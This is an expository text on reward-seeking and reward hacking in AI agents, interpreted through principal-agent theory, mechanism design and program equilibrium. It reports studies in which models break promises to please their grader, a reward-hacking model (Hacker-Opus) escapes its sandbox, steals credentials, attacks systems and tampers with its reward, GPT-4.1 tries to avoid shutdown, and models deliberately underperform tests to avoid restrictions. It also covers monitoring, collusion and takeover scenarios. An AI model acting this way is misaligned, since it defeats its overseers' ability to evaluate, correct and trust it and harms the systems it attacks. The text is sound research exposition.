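### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that follows its developers' wishes behaves like one that follows its grader, the process that scores its work, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of agent by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI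 leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without it. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts:

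| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mainly on what it believed the grader rewarded, even though its documents attributed the opposite preference to the leadership. Before reading any documents, it had broken its promise about as often as it did after reading those about completion, so only the documents about honesty changed its behaviour. The researchers also tested preferences between equivalent styles of code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and the leadership.

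The experiment is good evidence that training with rewards can make a model more responsive to its grader, at least before safety training. It does not show that the model values the grader's approval for its own sake. An agent that wanted to avoid retraining would also have reason to please its grader, and Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of agent as reward-seeking.

Outside such experiments, agents have also shown a strong interest in scoring. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an evaluation scored them.

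### Generalisation in pigeons and mazes

Any prediction about a trained agent also depends on how its behaviour generalises to new situations. In 1956, the psychologists Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured this in pigeons. They trained the birds to peck at a disc lit with one colour, then tested them with others. The pigeons also pecked at similar colours, but less as the wavelength moved further from the original in either direction. Responding to stimuli that resemble the trained one is called stimulus generalisation, and the curve of responses against wavelength is a generalisation gradient.

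Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a comparable experiment on neural networks. They trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then retrained many of them on a second object. They then put two objects in each maze, often ones the agents had never seen, and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

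The first analysis covered 108 of these agents. Their choices were fairly consistent, although they had never been trained to choose between objects. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually affected choices more than colour did, and agents continued to value features of the first object after training on the second.

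To explain these preferences, Brown and Young drew on the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In a simplified version of their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises that sum to a target by changing every feature equally:

change in each feature = (target − object's current value) / number of features

Suppose the target is 4 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then worth 2, so training on it adds 1 to red and 1 to ring. Ring ends at 1, but it would have reached 2 if the agent had trained only on red rings. The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, so it will tend to prefer the cross, even though it was looking for rings most recently.

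This is blocking, and Brown and Young found the same pattern in their agents. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the second object's new feature less. The full model also allows for some features being more noticeable than others and for the network confusing features with one another. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives did. However, a version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order accounted for little of the variation. The study used one type of network, one training method and one kind of task.

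### How trained reward hacking generalises

Guttman and Kalish could order colours by wavelength, so they could predict roughly which colours their pigeons would respond to. Nobody has a comparable scale for tasks given to a language model, and two tasks that look very different to us may have something in common for the model.

In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues tested how far reward hacking spreads, using a dataset called School of Reward Hacks. *RH-Detect* (2026) describes it as a set of short language and coding tasks whose prompts specify a measure that the model can exploit. In an invented example, the prompt asks for a clear summary and says it will be scored by counting certain words, and the answer just repeats those words. Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and three smaller models on more than a thousand such examples, all harmless in themselves. The models then exploited scoring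 methods in new settings. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice, talked about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown, none of which the training examples had involved.

This experiment trained models to copy hacks that the researchers supplied. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead let a model discover hacks through reinforcement learning. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 environments that they knew to be hackable, all from Anthropic's production training. In simulations modelled on recent security incidents, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it read notes in which a previous agent had abandoned an attack for ethical reasons, then carried out an attack anyway. It was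 also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to get rewards beyond the current task. They had chosen environments that were hackable, so the results show what can happen when developers don't prevent hacking, not how often it happens in normal training. But the model's willingness to tamper is closer than ordinary specification gaming to the reward optimization Turner doubted.

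Training a model to reward hack can also make it more responsive to its grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a copy that other researchers had trained to reward hack. They measured how much more often each model used a coding style when it believed that the grader preferred that style and an opposing party did not than when it believed the reverse. The average difference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the copy.

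### Telling a model that hacking is permitted

Skinner's animals learned when a response would be rewarded as well as which response to make. A pigeon that gets food for pecking only while a light is on will soon peck mainly when it is on. Developers can try to use a prompt in the same way, so that a model learns to hack its reward only when someone asks it to.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B, a small language model, only on hacks, which were solutions that passed a visible test by writing its answer into the code. They tried four instructions that asked for such solutions, such as code that should "only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs", adding them to the training prompts and removing them for testing. The models trained with these instructions hacked less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained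 on the same solutions without them. With two of the instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

Unrelated instructions worked much worse. In most of the experiments, requests that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also prevented more of it afterwards. This resembles blocking, because training has less left to change when the request already makes the model hack. But the exact wording could matter too. In an experiment on flattery, telling a model to "behave as if" a solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

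A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow sets of bad examples. For three such sets, calling the model a "malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts almost eliminated the broad misalignment, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

Both papers trained models on fixed examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the method has given only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The model also still learns the behaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that misalignment can reappear when something in a prompt resembles the training context. Similarly, a pigeon that has learned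 to peck when a light is on may also peck at a light of a slightly different colour.

### Reward as a signal and as a goal

The mathematics of reinforcement applies to AI agents, provided that "reward" means a number used to change an agent's weights, whether or not the agent wants it or knows about it. Training then corrects errors and strengthens rewarded behaviour much as the psychologists' rules describe.

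The prediction that a trained agent will seek reward applies to an AI system only if there is evidence that the system represents what its grader rewards and acts on it, even against its developers' wishes. Hacker-Opus and the late version of o3 did so in some of the tests described here, but Hacker-Opus behaved well where it saw no clear grader. Developers therefore need to test each system both on tasks where it expects a score and on tasks where it does not.

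## Principal-agent theory, contracts and mechanism design

Employers also use rewards to change behaviour, but announce them in advance. A bonus can influence a worker who has never received one, because he knows about it and wants the money. Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, studies what a principal should offer an agent when the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows.

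### Hidden actions, hidden information and rents

Economists call the problem of hidden actions moral hazard and the problem of hidden information adverse selection. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates moral hazard with a gold miner. If he works hard, which costs him the equivalent of $10, he finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 worth with probability 1/3. If he takes it easy, the probabilities are reversed. Hard work raises the average find from $1,000 to $1,500. But the mine's owner sees only the gold, and on a fixed wage the miner has no reason to make the effort.

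She can offer a bonus for the larger find. Hard work raises his chance of getting the bonus by 1/3, so the bonus must be at least $30 to cover his $10 of effort. With a $30 bonus, he receives $20 on average for work that costs him $10. The other $10 is an agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, because the principal cannot see everything. Rauba and colleagues set the bonus at $100, which is more than their figures require if he cares only about his average gain.

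The miner's rent also depends on the owner being unable to fine him. If she could pay him $20 for a large find and charge him $10 for a small one, he would still be $30 better off with a large find than a small one, but his average pay would be only $10.

Hidden information produces rents too. Suppose a translation is worth $100 to a company, and the translator's minimum price is either $40 or $60, with equal probability, but only she knows which. An offer of $60 always succeeds and gains the company $40. An offer of $40 gains $60 if she accepts, but she accepts only half the time, so the average gain is $30. The company therefore offers $60, and a translator who would have accepted $40 earns a rent of $20.

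Rauba and colleagues apply principal-agent theory to systems in which one language-model agent assigns parts of a task to others. The supervising agent sees their answers, but usually not everything they read or how they reasoned. The other agents could therefore hide both actions and information. It is less clear what rent they would gain by doing so, because a rent has to be something the agent wants, such as computing time it could spend on another goal.

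### The dispute over smarter agents

In 2019, Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as higher profits or fewer complaints to the police, and people gradually lose their influence over society. Some systems might also seek influence for themselves and eventually take control when many automated systems fail at once.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that this did not fit what economists had found about agents. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents and predict modest rents and losses. Hanson thought both would plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so people would still gain from more capable agents. He doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch who chose cleverer ministers would be worse off. He argued that anyone who believed AI agents would be radically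 different should have to justify that belief.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, argued that economists find modest losses from principal-agent problems because they study agents whom courts or rivals can punish. He used historical child monarchs as counterexamples. Richard III of England deposed Edward V, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in present-day Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Whether anyone could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents is a separate question.

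A reader replied that Armstrong had picked only rulers who lost their thrones. To show that a gap in ability is dangerous, Armstrong would need evidence that child rulers are deposed more often than adult ones. The criticism is fair, but the examples still show that an agent can take everything from a principal who cannot punish him.

Economists' findings are also weaker evidence about superhuman agents than Hanson suggested. If every agent in a model is perfectly rational, the model cannot show what happens when agents become smarter. Very few models have a principal who is less rational than the agent. Most also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the unforeseen harmful actions that worry many AI safety researchers. In these models, a small change in how effort affects outcomes can completely change the best contract.

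Christiano did not think his scenario required unusually high rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and then use the resulting influence against people. A model of the original contract measures the agent's rents but does not cover how the agent later uses them.

Some of the factors Hanson lists have opposite implications for AI. Agency problems are worse when agents are hard to replace and when they can coordinate with one another. Copies of an AI model are easy to replace, so competition between them could keep rents low, but they might also cooperate against their principal more easily than human workers. Comparing the two effects would require modeling the particular system and the work it does.

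### Paying for the task that can be measured

A principal can also lose out by rewarding exactly what she asked for. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of this problem in 1991. Suppose a technician works ten hours a day, divided between repairing machines and training apprentices. Her employer can count the repairs but cannot measure the training. Spending h hours on either task is worth 100√h dollars to him, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. On a flat wage, she has no preference between the tasks and divides her time as he asks. If he pays a bonus for each repair, she stops training apprentices:

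| How he pays her | Hours on repairs | Hours on training | Value of her work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 5 | 5 | $447 |
| Bonus for repairs | 10 | 0 | $316 |

Even a tiny bonus has this effect if she cares only about money, because training earns her nothing extra. The employer may be better off without the bonus even if it makes her work longer. If she would work only six hours on a flat wage, three on each task, her work would be worth $346, more than she produces in ten hours of repairs. The bonus raises the value of her work only if she would otherwise work less than five hours.

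Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw the same lesson for AI, that improving performance on what developers can measure may worsen performance on what they cannot. This problem differs from the statistical failure of proxies described earlier because the employer's count of repairs is accurate, and the harm comes from the technician spending less time on training.

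### Deriving reward hacking from limited evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. Their main result starts from four assumptions:

- the quality of an agent's work has several dimensions;
- the evaluation covers only some of them;
- the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation;
- the agent has limited resources.

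Wang and Huang think that no alignment researcher could deny these. Their proof also needs a more specific assumption, that the agent acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. Its weight on each quality is:

λr + (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's value to the principal, and r is how strongly the evaluation rewards that quality, with r = 0 if the evaluation does not cover it. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

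For example, suppose a coding agent divides ten units of computation between making its program pass tests and making the code readable, and the evaluation rewards only passing tests. The quality of each equals the square root of the computation spent on it, and w is 1 for both. If r is 1 for passing tests and 0 for readability, and λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. Its best split is eight units on tests and two on readability, where an extra unit would add the same weighted quality to either task. The total quality is √8 + √2, or about 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an equal split. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends 9.9 units on tests and the total falls to 3.46.

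Under these assumptions, an agent partly driven by an evaluation will spend too little on qualities the evaluation ignores. Developers can reduce the loss by lowering λ, covering more qualities or rewarding the covered ones less strongly. In the example with λ at 0.5, halving r raises the total from 4.24 to about 4.39. An AI agent doesn't get tired, so its limited resource has to be something like computation or the length of an answer. The argument does not apply where improving one quality takes nothing from another.

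Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which qualities an agent will neglect: the agent's weight on each quality divided by the principal's. Developers can examine a reward model directly to estimate how strongly it rewards each quality, whereas an employer can only guess how a worker will respond to a bonus. However, their claim that an index above 1 always means too much effort is wrong when there are more than two qualities. Suppose three qualities are each worth 1 to the principal, the evaluation rewards them at 11, 3 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The second quality has an index of 2, but in the square-root example it receives only one of the ten units of computation when it should get 3.3, because the first quality takes almost nine.

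Their most worrying claim is that reward hacking will grow without limit as agents get more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check and that many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent used one tool's output properly in the next. If every pair adds one, there are 55 qualities to check with ten tools and 5,050 with a hundred. A developer who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools, but only 10% with a hundred.

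Falling coverage does not by itself show that hacking gets worse. The proof relies on losses rising with the share of unchecked qualities, which Wang and Huang have not established. Many of the new qualities may matter little, or improve along with ones that developers do check. One score can depend on many qualities, although Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator that gives a single score covers only one dimension. If that score equalled the principal's own valuation, an agent that maximised it would do exactly what she wanted. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model different numbers of tools, but report no such experiment.

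### A reward function as an incomplete contract

In theory, an employer could avoid neglected tasks with a contract that specified the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write such a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function has gaps for similar reasons:

| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of a circumstance | Nobody foresaw a side effect |
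| Drafting more terms costs too much | Designing more rewards costs too much |
| A court could not verify a term | No known method can teach the agent what a term means |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to revise the reward |

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" takes an example from a 2016 list of AI safety problems. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned its route when the room was empty, and it knocks over a vase that now stands in the way. A removal worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even if her contract had no clause about vases.

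Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference between the human worker and the robot to the implied terms of the worker's contract. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other people may not hire her, and she may feel ashamed. Courts and customs fill the gaps in human contracts, and people learn to anticipate how they will do so, but the robot has only its reward function.

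Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but breaking one may be right if the boxes contain medical supplies that injured people urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against taking them.

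Recognising a norm and giving it weight are separate abilities. GPT-4o's sensible moral reasons for refusing Thorstad's request suggest that language models have made the first much easier to build. But a system can recognise a norm and still give it no weight, as when Hacker-Opus ignored an earlier agent's ethical objections to an attack.

Filling a gap later can also be difficult. An employer who wants to change a contract usually has to offer the worker at least as much as the old one did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might similarly have to buy out an AI system that could resist changes to its reward function. If the system cannot resist, designers can simply retrain it.

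### The revelation principle

A principal can design rules that lead an agent to reveal what she needs to know, instead of trying to anticipate everything about it. Economists call this mechanism design. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only his own value. The higher bidder wins and pays what he bid. If each expects the other to bid half of his value, each does best by bidding half of his own, so a bidder who values the painting at $80 bids $40.

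The auctioneer could instead ask both bidders for their values and charge the winner half of what he reported. Reporting $60 would then have the same effect as bidding $30 in the first auction, and the bidder has already found that bidding $40 is better. He therefore reports his true value of $80, and the result of the auction is the same.

The revelation principle generalises this example. If people respond to a set of rules in the way that is best for each of them, a designer can get the same result with rules under which each does best by telling the truth. To find the best rules, she therefore needs to consider only those that make truth-telling best. In 1982 Roger Myerson extended the principle to agents who also take actions. The rules must then make it best for each agent both to report honestly and to follow the designer's recommendation.

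In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) adapt mechanism design to AI agents. Their designer does not know what an agent wants, knows or can do. First, the agent reports on itself. The mechanism then recommends a plan and sets rewards and limits that may depend on the report. Finally, the agent learns more about the situation and acts. A report can be anything the designer observes before deciding how to treat the agent, including test results, interview answers or its record on earlier tasks. The rules must also deter an agent from combining a lie in its report with later disobedience, even if neither would benefit it alone.

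Bergemann and colleagues assume that agents can hide ability but cannot fake it, whereas most textbook versions of the revelation principle let any agent make any report. A strong chess player, for example, can lose on purpose, but a beginner cannot choose to beat a grandmaster. A high score is therefore proof of ability, but a low score may come from a capable agent that is holding back.

The revelation principle still holds when each agent can pass for only some of the others, provided that an agent A that can pass for B can also pass for anything B can pass for. Suppose B does best under the original rules by passing for C, and so gets C's treatment. The truthful version of those rules gives B the same treatment for reporting honestly. If A can pass for B but not for C, A can now get C's treatment by claiming to be B, which the original rules did not allow. The condition is reasonable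 when agents differ in ability and pretend by underperforming, because an agent that can do everything B can do can also underperform in any way B can.

### When an agent has a reason to hide its ability

Companies increasingly use test results to decide what an AI system may do, and Bergemann and colleagues ask when a system would benefit from underperforming. In a version of their example, an agent chooses how many machines to use for a job. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the agent knows it. The agent wants to use b more machines than that, while the company wants to minimise the average squared error. The company can cap the number of machines at a.

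A looser limit helps when the job really needs more machines and hurts when it does not. The benefit of raising the limit slightly, when a is above b, is proportional to:

(100 − a)² − b²

This is zero at a = 100 − b, so an agent that wants 30 extra machines should have a limit of 70. If an agent is too weak to manage that many machines, its own ability is the limit. The following invented figures give two cases:

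| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Most machines it can manage | 60 | 100 |
| **Case 1:** extra machines it wants | 40 | 10 |
| Best limit | 60 | 90 |
| **Case 2:** extra machines it wants | 10 | 50 |
| Best limit | 60 | 50 |

In the first case, the strong agent gets the looser limit by showing what it can do. The weak agent cannot imitate it, so the company does as well as if it knew which agent it had. In the second case, the strong agent would prefer to pass for the weak one and get a limit of 60. If both agents are equally likely, the company's best policy is to give both a limit of 60, so the test makes no difference.

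Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version, in which testing works perfectly if more capable agents are less biased and is no better than a common limit if they are more biased. Some real models appear to respond to this kind of incentive. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately did worse on a test after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Their result is hard to apply because the designer has to know how bias changes with capability, which is one of the main things people disagree about.

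Uncertainty about an agent's bias also justifies a tighter limit. Suppose the company knows that an agent can manage any number of machines, but thinks it is equally likely to want 10 or 50 extra. The best limit is 100 − √((10² + 50²)/2), or about 64, whereas it would be 70 if the agent were known to want the average of 30 extra. Offering the agent a choice of limits would not help, because an agent with either bias could make any report.

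The company could instead ask a weaker AI system to monitor the strong one. Suppose the monitor can tell how biased the strong agent is, but is itself biased toward using 10 machines too many. If it can set the agent's rewards, it can make the agent use exactly 10 too many, for a squared error of 100. If it can only approve the agent or impose a fixed 50 machines, it will approve both an agent biased toward 30 extra machines, for an error of 900, and an unbiased agent, for an error of 0. When half of agents are biased toward 30 extra and the rest are unbiased, giving the monitor control of rewards reduces the average error from 450 to 100. When only one agent in twenty is biased, it raises the average error from 45 to 100.

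### Rewards that cost nothing

Limits remove options, but some of the mechanisms Bergemann and colleagues propose depend on rewards. Wages cost money, and a worker with no savings cannot pay a large fine, but a developer can multiply an AI agent's reward by a thousand by changing one number. If rewards are free and unlimited, the miner's rent costs the mine owner nothing, so she no longer has to worry about it.

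This assumption gives the designer a great deal of power when several agents know something about one another. Suppose two AI agents inspect a program, and both want the company to release it whether or not it has a fault. There is a 50% chance that it has a fault, and if it does, exactly one of them finds it. An agent that finds nothing should therefore think there is a 2/3 chance that the other found nothing either, while an agent that finds the fault can be certain that the other did not.

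The mechanism scores each report by how well the belief that goes with it predicts the other agent's report. If the other agent is honest, the average scores are:

| What the agent found | Score if it reports nothing | Score if it reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| A fault | 7/9 | 1 |

Honesty raises the average score by 2/9 either way. If an agent could gain 100 by lying, the designer could multiply the scores by 450 to remove the temptation. Another part of the reward cancels the agent's own preferences among the outcomes the designer wants to allow, and the mechanism prohibits every other action. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can use this method to get any behaviour the agents can carry out, provided agents with different private information have different beliefs about one another. But the designer must know what those beliefs would be, and the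 proof shows only that honesty is one stable result. Bergemann and colleagues leave ways of deterring collusion to later work.

The theory also requires agents to respond to promised rewards. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did not write better when their favourite causes stood to benefit, so a stated preference is not enough to make a reward work as an incentive. The late version of o3 came closer, because it adjusted its behaviour to whatever it believed its grader rewarded. But that shows sensitivity to a familiar kind of grading, and nobody has shown that a model would respond in proportion to a reward 450 times as large.

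Bergemann and colleagues point out that training strengthens whatever scores well, so it could produce the same behaviour in a model that does not understand its incentives. This defence is reasonable for rewards the model has encountered many times, but less convincing for new rules, which a worker can read and respond to on the first day.

Training a model on rewards that exaggerate the differences between a user's values can serve her better than training it on the values themselves. In an example from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values these answers at 1 and 2. If developers use those values as rewards, with a typical penalty for departing from the original model, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%, and the average value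 to her is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

Exaggerated rewards are therefore useful, as the economists' theory suggests, but Wang and colleagues cap them because very large rewards push the model far from its original behaviour and make reward hacking more likely. Multiplying every reward by 450 has the same effect as making the penalty for moving away from that behaviour 450 times weaker. Using larger rewards costs the developer no money, but it may make the model's answers worse if the reward contains errors.

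### A verdict on each tool

An AI system can earn an **agency rent** only if it can keep something it wants, and economists' modest estimates of the size of these rents apply only if someone can enforce the terms the system works under.

The multitask model applies to AI agents if its terms are reinterpreted. "Effort" has to mean a limited resource such as computation, and the bonus corresponds to whatever the evaluation encourages in training. The agent then neglects unrewarded tasks for the same reason the technician does.

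The theory of **incomplete contracts** also applies to AI agents if we treat the reward function as the contract. Designers have to give the machine some substitute for the courts, customs and feelings that fill the gaps in contracts between people.

The revelation principle applies to AI agents but needs reinterpreting, because a "report" now includes test results and past behaviour, and an agent can understate its ability but not overstate it. Mechanisms that rely on free and unlimited rewards apply only if their designers can show that the particular system responds to such rewards and that larger rewards do not also lead it to exploit errors in them.

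## Game theory for agents that can read each other's code

A principal who employs several agents can design their rewards together. When AI agents that work for different people interact, nobody may be able to do this, and each agent's best action can depend on what the others do. Game theory is the study of such situations.

Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to let the other use their spare disk space. Call them Anna and Ben, and call sharing "cooperating" and refusing "defecting". With typical payoffs, Anna's first, this is the prisoner's dilemma:

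| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting instead of 0. The same is true for Ben, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would prefer that they both cooperate.

This reasoning assumes that each player chooses without seeing how the other decides, so Anna's decision cannot change Ben's. People sometimes get around this with conditional promises. For example, the paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A rival then gains nothing by undercutting them, so all the shops can charge as much as a monopolist would. Promises between programs can be much more detailed, because one program can read all of another's code before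 it acts.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which the players choose programs instead of actions.

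Suppose Anna and Ben both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Ben submits anything else, Anna's program defects, and he gets 1 at most. Neither can gain by switching, so they cooperate in a single round, even without a court to enforce an agreement or future rounds in which to retaliate.

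This equilibrium is fragile. If Ben renames one variable, his program still does the same job, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Anna could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

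### Cooperating after finding a proof

Anna's program could instead run Ben's program and copy its decision. But if Ben's program does the same, each keeps running the other and neither ever reaches a decision.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in a formal system of arithmetic. As long as that system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

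It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their instructions. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

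1. If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot then cooperates, so S is true.
3. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that S is true if S is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.

Both FairBots therefore find the proof and cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, not on their exact text, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

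A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the result for FairBots that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. They cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, and defect if it is too low for any proof to fit.

Small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. One variant cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped, even though their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collects surprises of this kind and leaves ten open problems, including what happens when this program meets the length-limited FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion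 in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves that problem for one formal system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. This improves its payoff, though many people would not want their AI agents to take advantage of trusting ones.

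### Cooperating after a simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simpler way to stop the endless chain of simulations. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. If ε is 0.05 and two such programs meet, the chain contains 19 simulations on average before one program cooperates unconditionally. Each program further up the chain then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

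To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose that Anna submits Oesterheld's program and Ben's program cooperates with hers with probability q. Hers then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. Putting this into the table of payoffs gives Ben an average of:

1.2 + 2.75q − 0.95q²

This rises from 1.2 if he always defects to 3 if he always cooperates, so he cannot improve on cooperating.

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but that another program can still run the network.

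With three players, however, each program has to simulate two others. If ε is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many further levels each simulation runs. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome possible in a program equilibrium.

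### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz proved that this range of outcomes is very wide. His result is a folk theorem, which is economists' name for a theorem showing that a game has a large set of equilibrium payoffs. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. The theorem states that a set of average payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of strategies produces those payoffs and every player receives at least their threat point.

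In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's threat point is 1. Suppose Anna and Ben agree to submit programs under which Anna always cooperates and Ben cooperates half the time. Anna gets 1.5 on average and Ben gets 4. Each program also checks the other's text and defects if the text differs from what was agreed. Anna would get at most 1 by submitting any other program, so she does best to accept the arrangement even though it strongly favours Ben.

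Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if one program always defects, the other does best by defecting too. The theorem therefore shows that agents able to read each other's code can cooperate, but not that they will. Cooperation among the players can also harm everyone else. For example, when the price-matching shops cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more.

### Playing against a copy of yourself

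Two copies of the same AI model might cooperate without reading each other's code. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same decision. Each should therefore cooperate, because the realistic outcomes are a payoff of 3 each if both cooperate or 1 each if both defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning superrationality. When the players are duplicates, philosophers call the game the twin prisoner's dilemma.

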